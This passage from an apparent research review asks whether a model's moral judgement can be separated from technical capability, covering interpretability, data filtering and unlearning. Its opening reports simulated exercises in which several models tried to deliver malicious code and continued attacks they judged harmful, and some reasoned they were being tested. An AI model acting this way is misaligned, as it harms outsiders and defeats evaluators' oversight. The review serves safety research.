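Other models also had a gap between judgement and conduct. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap.

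### Why some models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent, Opus 5 in 1 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

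Two models may both have an attack rate of zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged, in its written reasoning, that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to. This may help explain why attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. An existing willingness to attack could lead to more attacks as models became better at overcoming obstacles.

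The lower rates in newer Claude models are only tentative evidence that Anthropic fixed the problem without making its models less capable. Those models were also much more likely to reason that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. A model that behaves well because it infers that it is being tested might behave differently in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their data cannot settle the question.

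Bostrom's orthogonality thesis was about what is possible in principle, but Mythos 5 is a real model that did not behave well despite great technical ability and some sound moral judgement. Together with the results on lying, it is strong evidence that capability does not guarantee good behaviour. Someone building the companion needs to know about the opposite case, a model with good moral judgement and little technical ability, and none of these experiments includes one. GPT-5.5 doesn't qualify, because it is a capable general model and was restrained largely by obstacles.

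The companion could also pass AISI's test despite having poor morals, because it would not know how to attack a software project. But it would need no knowledge of chemistry or programming to lie or to encourage a lonely user to drop his friends. A useful test of its conduct would have to give it opportunities to do harm of that kind.

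## Where moral and social reasoning sit inside a network

Test scores and conduct can't show whether a model uses the same parts of its network for a question about a quarrel and a question about algebra. If the parts differ, an engineer might be able to damage the model's algebra and leave its social understanding intact, which would make the two functionally separable. Researchers can test this on an open model because they can record every number the network computes as it reads, change some of them and see how the answers change.

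### How to locate an ability

The usual method, *functional localisation*, comes from neuroscience. Volunteers in a brain scanner read two sets of closely matched stories. In a target story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out for a run. In a control story, a bus company changes a departure time after printing its timetable. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first involves somebody's belief. Brain regions that are more active during the target stories are candidates for supporting theory of mind.

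A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every word fragment, and each position in the list is called a *unit*. To localise an ability, researchers give the model both sets of stories and record the value of every unit just before the model answers. They then calculate how reliably each unit distinguishes the two sets:

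t = (average value on target stories − average value on control stories) / (standard error of that difference)

Researchers select the units with the largest t, ignoring its sign, up to some limit such as 1 percent of the network. They then switch these units off by setting them to zero (a form of *ablation*) and test the model on new tasks. Removing any 1 percent of a network may do harm, so they also switch off the same number of other units for comparison. Good evidence of a separate ability requires that switching off the selected units does more harm than switching off the comparison units on tasks that need the ability, and less harm on tasks that don't.

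Early attempts to find theory of mind in this way failed. The first team to apply the method to language models found units important for grammar, but no strong localisation of theory of mind. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, then tried it on 16 models, five of which could also read images. Removing the units that responded most to false-belief stories did not harm theory of mind significantly more than removing random units or the least responsive ones. Removing units chosen for responding differently to hard and easy sums lowered scores on all three theory-of-mind tests more than removing the false-belief units did.

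This could mean that social reasoning and arithmetic share units, or that units selected using hard arithmetic problems matter for any demanding task. It could also mean that the method had too little data. Jamaa and colleagues used only ten false-belief stories and ten control stories, and among thousands of units, many will seem to respond more strongly to one set by chance.

### Theory of mind and implied meaning

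In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with 1,400 stories and questions. They tested whether models use the same machinery for theory of mind and for *pragmatics*, working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony or a hint. Across 48 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. Some of this correlation is expected because larger models did better on both. But theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of basic language ability did, even after controlling for model size. The researchers did not make the same comparison with a broad capability score such as MMLU.

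The ablations used 20 of these models and four sets of localising stories. The first set concerned false beliefs and desires, the second a speaker's intentions, the third the beliefs of players in economic games, and the fourth moral intent, meaning a person's responsibility for a decision.

Averaged over all models and story sets, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on theory of mind and pragmatics slightly more than ablating the least responsive units did. If a model starts at 60 percent on theory of mind, the published estimates correspond to a fall to about 54 percent with the selected units ablated and about 55 percent with the least responsive units ablated. Most of the drop therefore came from removing that many units, regardless of which ones.

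The evidence that the damage was specific to social tasks is also weak. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible drop on the two basic language tests, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true drop could have been larger than the one for theory of mind. They also could not show that pragmatics dropped more than basic language. In two tests of more general ability, analogical reasoning did not drop consistently, but *entity tracking*, which requires a model to keep track of things as they change over a text, dropped about as much as theory of mind.

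The units found with the moral stories, which are the most relevant here, very reliably distinguished moral stories from control stories, even in held-out examples. Yet removing them did not harm theory of mind or pragmatics credibly more than removing comparison units did. Only the units found with the false-belief and economic-game stories mattered more than the comparison units. The experiment did not test moral judgement, so the moral units might still matter for that.

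### Separate neurons for separate kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports a much cleaner separation. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The nine social tasks cover emotions, beliefs, goals and relationships, and two require judgements about what is morally wrong or socially appropriate.

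Every question comes in two versions with different correct answers. In one, Ali has just won a competition and the model should predict that he feels joyful. In the other he has lost and should feel sad. The researchers gave each neuron, a unit inside one of the main components of a layer, this score:

score = (value on the original − value on the alternative) × (effect on the answer of a small change in the value)

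A neuron scores high only if it responds differently to winning and losing and also influences the answer. For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons, between about 1,300 and 2,500 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons kept for both divided by the number kept for either. Overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone nearly reproduced the four domains.

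The researchers then set the neurons for one task to the values they take on the alternative version of a second task and measured how much accuracy on the second task fell.

| Domain of the altered neurons | Number of tasks | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
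| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average fall was 25.9 percent within a domain and 2.5 percent across domains. About two-thirds of the within-domain task pairs come from formal reasoning, so the first figure mostly describes that domain. Social reasoning separates from the other three domains, but it is the least unified of the four. The neurons for one social task had only a modest effect on the other social tasks, so working out how someone feels and judging whether an action is appropriate may use fairly different neurons.

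Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, which alone could have produced the grouping. To check, the researchers ran the analysis on GPT-2, an old model that can represent the meanings of social and physical words but could not do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Further tests that controlled for similar wording also suggested that the neurons reflect what the model computes.

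These results suggest that an engineer could disrupt a model's arithmetic and coding with little harm to its answers about people, which is good news for the companion. But the scoring method misses much of what the domains might share. A neuron with the same value on both versions of a question scores zero, even if the model needs it to answer both. Neurons that identify whom "he" refers to would be an example. Low overlap is therefore compatible with a large common core, much as in Thomson's theory of many small shared abilities. The method also covered only neurons at the last position before the answer, and left out *attention*, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another. None of the tasks tested specialist knowledge, so the results provide little evidence about whether knowledge of chemistry is separate from social understanding.

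### A few weights that many abilities need

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) also found shared machinery in the attention mechanism. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, they looked for individual parameters, or weights, that matter for theory of mind. They estimated how much each weight affected a model's errors on false-belief stories, then selected the most sensitive ones, except any that were also important for predicting ordinary text. They replaced each selected weight with the average of the unselected weights in the same part of the network. Sometimes they changed as little as 0.001 percent of the weights, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

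Changing selected weights lowered the average theory-of-mind score by between 6 and 23 percentage points in 13 of the 14 models that record word order in the most common way. Changing random weights had no such effect. The reported falls are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers tried many amounts of change for each model and reported the one that lowered the score most.

The damage extended beyond theory of mind. The altered models became worse at copying out a passage they had just read, especially a long one, and most scored lower on MMLU, with business ethics among the subjects that fell most. In one Llama model, accuracy on some false-belief questions rose from 87.5 to 96 percent, while accuracy on questions about an open container fell from 41 to 17 percent. If the model had simply lost the ability to represent false beliefs, its accuracy on false-belief questions should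 not have risen.

Wu and colleagues traced the effect to *positional encoding*, the way a model keeps track of word order. Most current models do this by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that depends on a word's position, so that a comparison between two words also reflects how far apart they are. The sensitive weights fed into the numbers that carry most of this information. Changing these weights sent attention to the wrong places, such as commas. Jamba, which does not use this encoding, scored 63 percent on theory of mind after the same treatment, up from 62.

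This result fits the entity-tracking result. To predict where Tom will look for his keys, a model has to keep a record of who moved what, in which order, and who was out at the time. It needs the same sort of record to follow a recipe or a laboratory procedure. The findings may also be compatible with those of Han and colleagues. A model could use separate neurons for the last steps of social and formal reasoning, and shared attention mechanisms to supply both sets of neurons with the relevant information. The two studies used models of quite different sizes, so this is only a plausible way to combine their findings.

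This kind of sharing is harmless for the companion, because its builder wants to remove its knowledge of chemistry, not its ability to follow a story. It would be an obstacle only if the shared parts also held the technical knowledge.

### Networks built with separate parts

Developers can build divisions into a network instead of searching for them in a finished one. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) started with five small pretrained models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They made four copies of every layer, called *experts*, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. At each layer, a small network called a router sends each word fragment to one expert.

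In the first of three training stages, the experts learned from 3,055 worked answers that GPT-4o had labelled phrase by phrase, with arithmetic assigned to the logic expert and remarks about feelings to the social one. In the second, the router learned to choose among the experts. In the third, the whole model trained on 939,000 ordinary instruction examples without labels, and the experts largely kept their specialities. The finished models matched or beat comparable models without labelled experts, so specialisation reduced performance little or not at all at this size.

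AlKhamissi and colleagues then removed one expert at a time. Removing the logic expert sharply lowered scores on two mathematics tests. Removing the social expert raised them slightly, apparently because the router had sometimes sent mathematical text to that expert by mistake. Removing the language expert lowered performance on all the benchmarks. Results on MMLU and a set of reasoning puzzles were more mixed, because some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert and others on several.

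The main benchmarks measured mathematics, puzzles and examination knowledge, so they establish that a model can do mathematics without its social expert. They don't test whether it can exercise good social judgement without its logic and world experts, which a builder of the companion needs to know. The paper includes examples in which a model with only its social expert active gives social responses. These are encouraging but far from a test of advice.

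Removing an expert also may not remove knowledge. Each of the four experts began as a complete copy of a pretrained layer, so all four initially contained whatever chemistry knowledge that layer held. The short specialised training taught the model which copy to use, but did not require the other three to lose that knowledge. Deleting the world expert would also be a poor choice because its training material mixed chemistry and biology with everyday physical common sense and cause and effect, which the companion needs to recognise a dangerous bathroom habit.

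These models also provide a check on functional localisation, because the researchers knew where the social part was. Localising with hard sums correctly identified the logic expert. Localising with ten pairs of theory-of-mind stories was much less successful at identifying the social expert, though it worked better in the larger model. The method may therefore explain some of the earlier failures to find theory of mind.

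Many large commercial and open models already contain experts, but developers add them mainly to save computing power, and each one's role develops during training. These experts do not seem to divide the work by subject as neatly. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) describes a preregistered causal test on Cohere's Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared under the test.

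A model can also become more "social" without added components. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, used prompts or fine-tuning to steer three models towards one of six domains, including social and numerical content. They then used the models' internal activity to predict brain scans of people reading or listening to language. On average, each specialised version had an advantage in predicting activity in the brain regions associated with its own domain. Since a prompt alone was enough, general models probably already contain social representations that an instruction can activate. But a prompt doesn't remove other knowledge, so a companion model made this way would still know chemistry.

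### Directions for moral concepts

Most of these experiments concern social reasoning. To look for moral concepts, researchers often use a *linear probe*. They run labelled sentences through a model, record the list of numbers at one layer and train a simple classifier on it. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers and labels the sentence "moral" if the total is high and "neutral" if it is low. If the classifier works on new sentences, the layer contains the distinction in a form that a weighted sum can recover. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activity along which moral and neutral sentences differ.

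In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for the moral concerns of care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. These six come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic. In base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the concepts were easy to detect almost from the first layer.

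The six moral directions are mostly distinct but have something in common. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines would be close to 1 if the model only detected moral content in general, and close to 0 if it represented the six concerns as unrelated. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Directions for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and formality, averaged 0.013 with the same method, which is almost exactly a right angle.

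It is less certain what the moral probes have in common. They may partly be picking up emotion, since moral sentences also tend to be emotional and Reblitz-Richardson did not compare them with a matched set of emotional but non-moral concepts. The choice of neutral sentences also affects how similar the probes look. When non-moral concepts all used one shared set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, higher than the moral average, simply because they shared that set. This did not affect the moral probes, which used separate matched sentences for each concern.

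The shared component forms early. The average cosine rose from 0.06 at the start of pretraining to 0.31 after 2,000 training steps and 0.34 after 5,000, then fell slightly to 0.29 by step 36,000. A network at step 5,000 has had little time to learn technical subjects, so recognising moral content probably doesn't depend on mastering them. This agrees with Zhu and Lazar's finding that small models know most of the considerations philosophers raise. The timing is weaker evidence about whether moral competence can develop separately from general ability, because even by step 5,000 the network had been learning from a broad mixture of text.

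Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied larger models and more natural text. They calculated directions for five moral concerns in 14 models, seven base models and their post-trained versions, and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven base models, each direction ranked a relevant post above an irrelevant one more than 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Pretraining alone had therefore produced the directions, though the separation was often modest. Post-training changed them in ways that varied by model family. It made care stand out more in a Llama model but made all five concerns less distinct in a Qwen model.

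Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what a model says. They used *steering*, which adds a multiple of a direction to the model's internal activity while it answers:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

Answers to a questionnaire about a moral concern shifted roughly in proportion to steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. Steering also shifted answers about political ideology and other values. MMLU scores were largely preserved at modest steering strengths.

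This is good evidence of one type of functional separability, because it changes which values a model endorses but leaves its general knowledge intact. It is close to a small practical example of the orthogonality thesis. It does not establish that moral judgement would survive the loss of general knowledge. Questionnaire answers are also a poor guide to verdicts on concrete cases, as the 2024 study of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 found.

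### From a moral concept to a moral judgement

A network may represent a moral concept distinctly and still be bad at moral reasoning, partly because it may not use the representation in the way the label suggests. A probe finds information present in a layer, whether or not later layers use it. The moral-intent units that Tsvilodub and colleagues found responded reliably to moral stories but had no special importance for the tasks the researchers tested. Steering avoids this problem by changing the network's activity, but it could shift questionnaire answers by making certain words more likely, without changing how the model weighs a case.

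Reasoning also requires a model to combine concepts. Reblitz-Richardson examined this with 300 dilemmas that each set two of the six concerns against each other. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more pain. On average, the directions for the two conflicting concerns accounted for only about 12 percent of the dilemma direction, compared with 4 percent for directions from unrelated concerns. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the rest as a representation of the conflict itself, but some of it may be noise, because each dilemma probe was trained on only about 16 pairs. Even a perfect representation of the conflict would not show whether the nurse did the right thing, or whether the model would change its verdict if the painkiller were likely to kill the patient.

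The larger problem is that a distinct representation can depend on knowledge from everywhere else in the network. The message from the man who cleans his bathroom with bleach and limescale remover contains no moral vocabulary and describes no injury. A direction for harm should respond to it, but can do so only if earlier layers already represent the fact that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas. A better experiment would use pairs of cases that contain no moral language and differ only in one technical fact that makes an action dangerous. It would check whether the harm direction responds to that fact and whether the model's advice changes with it. If an engineer removed such a model's knowledge of chemistry, a probe might still find the harm direction intact, but the model would miss the danger and tell the man to open a window.

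## What happens when knowledge is withheld during training

*Pretraining filtering* means leaving a subject, such as chemistry, out of the training text. It directly tests developmental separability, because the model acquires whatever judgement it has without learning that subject. The developer first divides the text into a *forget set*, which the model should not learn, and a *retain set*, which it should. A good filter makes the model as bad as possible on the forget set and no worse on the retain set.

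For the companion, the forget set would contain chemistry, biology and programming, and the retain set would contain what people write about their families, illnesses and jobs. Much ordinary text belongs to both. A daughter's account of her father's dementia includes some biology, and the warning on a bottle of bleach contains chemistry the companion needs.

### Ways to withhold knowledge

The simplest method is to drop whole documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with text related to biological weapons, flagging every document that contained at least two terms from a long list that included words such as "pathogen". Their stricter filter discarded all the flagged documents, which were between 8 and 9 percent of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of pretraining and restored those it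 rated harmless. Such filters discard a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that when this classifier is set to catch 98 percent of the hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous.

A finer method filters tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Suppose a memoir contains the sentence "The scan showed a glioma in the left temporal lobe, and he rang his sister before he left the car park." A document filter for medicine might drop the whole chapter, while a token filter should drop only the diagnosis, so the model could still learn that people turn to family after bad news. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried two versions. In *loss masking*, the model reads the medical words as context but isn't trained to predict them. In *removal*,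 a placeholder also replaces the words, so the model never sees them.

*Gradient routing*, introduced in 2024, keeps all the text but controls which part of the network learns from it. It does this by modifying gradients, the changes to each parameter that the training program calculates from a batch of text. Shilov and colleagues developed a variant, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which sets aside a few neurons and attention components in each layer for the forget set. For text labelled as forget material, the program sets the gradients of all the other parameters to zero, so only the set-aside part learns. For text labelled as safe, it switches the set-aside part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer deletes the set-aside part.

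Unlike dropping documents, SGTM tolerates missing labels. Once the set-aside part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled forget material mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues showed this with short stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the forget set. They trained one model on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After they deleted the set-aside part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent as many. Leakage into the rest of the model also shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though even the largest of these is tiny.

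### What goes missing along with the subject

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a nearby subject. They chose medicine because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth removing. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing power. Prediction improves slowly as computing power grows, so the model with tokens removed was not 7,000 times worse at medicine, but its loss of knowledge was severe. Filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions.

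Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable decline in biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects, although they add in a caption that token filtering slightly reduced biology scores. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found clearer damage using a more sensitive measure, the *loss* on the right answer. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer. Examination scores count only whether a model picks the right answer. A model can assign the right answer a lower probability and still pick it, so loss reveals damage that doesn't show up in scores.

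Their method, DETER, combines filtering with active suppression. They first dropped the documents with the most medical content, up to 20 percent of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the dropped documents to make that text less probable. They compared this with document filtering alone and with their own run of Rathi and Radford's token removal. The table gives the increase in loss relative to an unfiltered model, for models with about a billion parameters.

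| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token removal | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Both kinds of filtering damaged biology about a third as much as medicine, and DETER damaged it about a seventh as much. All three methods damaged other subjects far less, so the damage seems to fall quickly with distance from the forget domain. This is encouraging for the companion, because advice about a family quarrel is further from medicine than biology is, but the experiment didn't measure the quality of advice. Some family questions are also closer to medicine than they look, such as whether a man with dementia should drive.

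How much suppression damages a neighbouring subject depends partly on how it is implemented. Training programs keep a running record of recent gradients and use it to set the size of the next change to the model's weights. In one experiment with a small model, Glarou and Jaggi compared keeping separate records for ordinary training and suppression with using a single shared one. The loss on biology text rose by 0.57 with separate records and by 25.6 with a shared one, while the loss on general text hardly differed. A large side effect may therefore result from a poor method, even if the two subjects have little in common.

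Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without biology, medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Leaving out biology alone made the model somewhat worse at the three neighbouring subjects, and leaving out all four made it worse still. The SGTM model performed between these two on the neighbouring subjects, while SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filtering method. On culture, geography, history and society, the SGTM model did slightly worse than a model trained on everything, a drop equivalent to losing about 5 or 6 percent of the training compute.

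Both filtered models did slightly better on culture, geography, history and society than the model trained on everything. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones spent more of them on the remaining subjects. This is useful evidence for the companion, because the stricter filter removed four sciences without harming the model's grasp of human affairs. But that filter left the rest of science and technology in place, and the evidence covers only how well a small model predicts encyclopedia articles. Predicting an article about a war or a film does not require the model to work out why someone's brother has stopped answering the phone.

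*Deep Ignorance* used the largest models of the four studies, with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models fell to chance on questions about biological threats when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss outside biology. They tested reading, everyday situations and physical common sense, such as how people use household objects, all of which the companion would need. They also tested the models on MMLU, leaving out four of its 57 subjects, in biology and genetics. The remaining 53 include Moral Scenarios, so the filtered models did answer some moral questions, but a drop in that one section would hardly change the total score.

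### Learning to refuse is easier than learning to judge

A model trained without data on a subject will still generate answers about it. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Another answer, fluent but wrong, listed dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. A developer therefore has to teach a filtered model how to respond to questions about the missing subject. One might expect this to be harder than teaching an unfiltered model, since a model trained without medical text may not recognise a medical question.

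Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions. The training examples paired common health questions with one-sentence refusals, and ordinary requests with normal answers. They then tried new questions of both kinds, repeating the experiment three times. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The loss-masking model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Of the three filtering methods, only token removal made this narrow form of alignment easier.

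The result seems to conflict with earlier studies of toxic text, such as insults and hate speech. Rathi and Radford cite several which found that models trained on less toxic text produce less of it, but are also worse at recognising it and harder to align on toxic requests. They think the findings are compatible because medicine has its own vocabulary. A model trained with removal has had no exposure to those words, so it can learn to refuse by distinguishing unfamiliar text from familiar text. Insults mostly consist of familiar words, so the model has to recognise how they are being used. The loss-masking result fits this explanation, because that model's training included plenty of medical words as context.

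The researchers also tested this by training simple probes on the models' internal activity, and the results support it. Probes on the filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered one, but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models could therefore detect text outside their knowledge, but represented very little about its content.

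Knowing which topics it lacks knowledge of may be enough for a model to refuse questions, but it is not enough for good judgement. Suppose a man asks for advice about a quarrel and mentions that he mixes bleach with limescale remover. A model trained to refuse chemistry questions might answer him anyway, because he seems to be asking about the quarrel. A refusal would be better than advice to open a window, but he still wouldn't be told to stop, because refusal training does not teach the model that the mixture can release chlorine gas.

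Moral judgement in general seems more like recognising toxic text than recognising medical text. A husband who controls his wife's money and checks her phone may describe both as care, in ordinary words. If the toxicity findings carry over, a builder who removed accounts of manipulation and abuse from the companion's training text, hoping to make the companion kinder, would make it worse at noticing manipulation and abuse. Removing organic chemistry would not carry that particular risk.

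Looking up the missing fact may work better than refusing. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each answerable by a non-expert who had read a short passage from a scientific paper. Their filtered models performed well when given the passage, so a reference work is a realistic aid for the companion. A user can also get round filtering by pasting in a dangerous passage, although that user must already have found it.

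Users who can retrain the model can try to restore the withheld knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtered models resisted 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Glarou and Jaggi found much less resistance when they measured how much medical text a filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. Their billion-parameter model needed 0.10 million tokens after document filtering and 2.09 million after DETER, which is about twenty times as many but still only about 0.01 percent of its pretraining tokens. The two results are hard to compare because the domains and tests differ.

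### Several subjects at once

All four studies withheld a single domain, and only one also dropped several sciences together, as a comparison. The companion would have to do without most technical subjects at once. Finding little harm from withholding one subject does not show that withholding all of them would also do little harm, because the remaining subjects can make up for a missing one. A model that has read no chemistry can still learn from a medical text that chlorine damages the lungs, and can still practise following long chains of cause and effect on physics or computer code. If technical reading helps a network learn to reason about people, as the mutualism theory would suggest, the harm might appear only when no technical reading is left.

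A limited search found no experiment that withheld technical subjects broadly and then tested moral or social reasoning. The closest examples are models trained only on old text. Their developers restrict the training text by date rather than subject, so the models still learn science, but only the science of their period.

One of the largest models trained only on old text is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including scientific journals and patents. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, compared it with a model of the same design trained on the modern web. The two performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the average gap between the models. Bad scans probably caused some of the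 remaining gap. In separate tests, models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. So a model can learn to handle language and simple numbers from a very different body of text, but Levine and colleagues report no tests of moral or social ability.

Everyday common sense may be more fragile. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books. The model scored 36 percent on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene from four options. GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019 with about a fifth as many parameters, scored 49 percent, and talkie scored 50 percent. The low score has several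 possible causes. The restricted library may have left the model with a poor grasp of daily life, but the scenes in the test are also modern, and the model had only 54 billion tokens of scanned text to learn from.

### Moral verdicts from old books

Talkie has given moral verdicts in one experiment. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) adapted 12 questions from old opinion polls into sentences for a model to complete with a verdict and a reason. One concerned a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. Each of the 240 participants tried to predict the answers of either talkie or GPT-5.5, and also chatted with that model. Afterwards, the talkie group's average rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest had fallen from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the GPT-5.5 group's had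 fallen from 5.54 to 5.39.

The experiment measured the participants' opinions, so it provides little evidence of how well talkie reasons. The researchers sampled several completions for each sentence and kept only ones that were coherent and not circular, which hides how often the model failed to give a sensible reason. In the free conversations, which are more revealing, participants often noticed talkie endorsing equality in the abstract and then judging particular groups in ways that contradicted it. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 had a similar gap between abstract values and concrete judgements despite their much broader training, so the narrow library may not be the cause.

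The training text affects which moral views a model learns. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained small models on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question in Galicia", one model produced a stock antisemitic figure, a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The prompt invited the subject, and a larger model given a neutral opening wrote a harmless birth notice. Still, a model that learns from text what people consider right and wrong will learn it from whatever text remains. If a builder replaced the scientific texts with Victorian novels, the model might understand family quarrels quite well but side with the father in most of them.

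Even talkie is an imperfect example of a model learning morals from restricted text. The filter missed some later text, from which the model learned about the United Nations. Its developers taught it to converse partly from etiquette and letter-writing manuals, but they also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. If talkie gives a user decent advice about a quarrel, that ability may come partly from the Claude models, which were trained on much broader text.

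## What removing knowledge from a trained model damages

A builder could instead start from a finished general model and remove its technical knowledge. *Unlearning* is any change to a trained model that makes it lose chosen knowledge or skills. It tests functional separability. It also avoids the risk that filtering may remove data moral judgement needs to form, because a general model has already been trained on any such data.

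### How a model unlearns a subject

Much of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the benchmark of knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber attacks on which more capable models scored higher. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 4,157 multiple-choice questions, and a later version has 3,668, according to *ICCU* (2026). The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, rather than the dangerous details themselves, because publishing those would help attackers. A good unlearning method lowers a model's WMDP score to 25 percent, the level of guessing, without changing its scores on other tests. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous questions. Users can often trick a model into answering anyway, but they can't extract knowledge it has truly lost.

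One of the most common methods is *representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU. The developer copies the model, then picks one layer and a random direction in the space of that layer's activity. Training adjusts the copy to make this total as small as possible:

(distance on forget text)² + weight × (distance on retain text)²

The first distance is between the copy's activity on forget text and a point some way along the random direction. The second is between the copy's activity and the original model's activity on retain text. Only some of the parameters in the chosen layer and the two before it change. When the copy processes text about engineering a virus, its later layers receive values they cannot use, and the answer becomes a guess or gibberish. The values they receive for text about a football match are almost the same as before.

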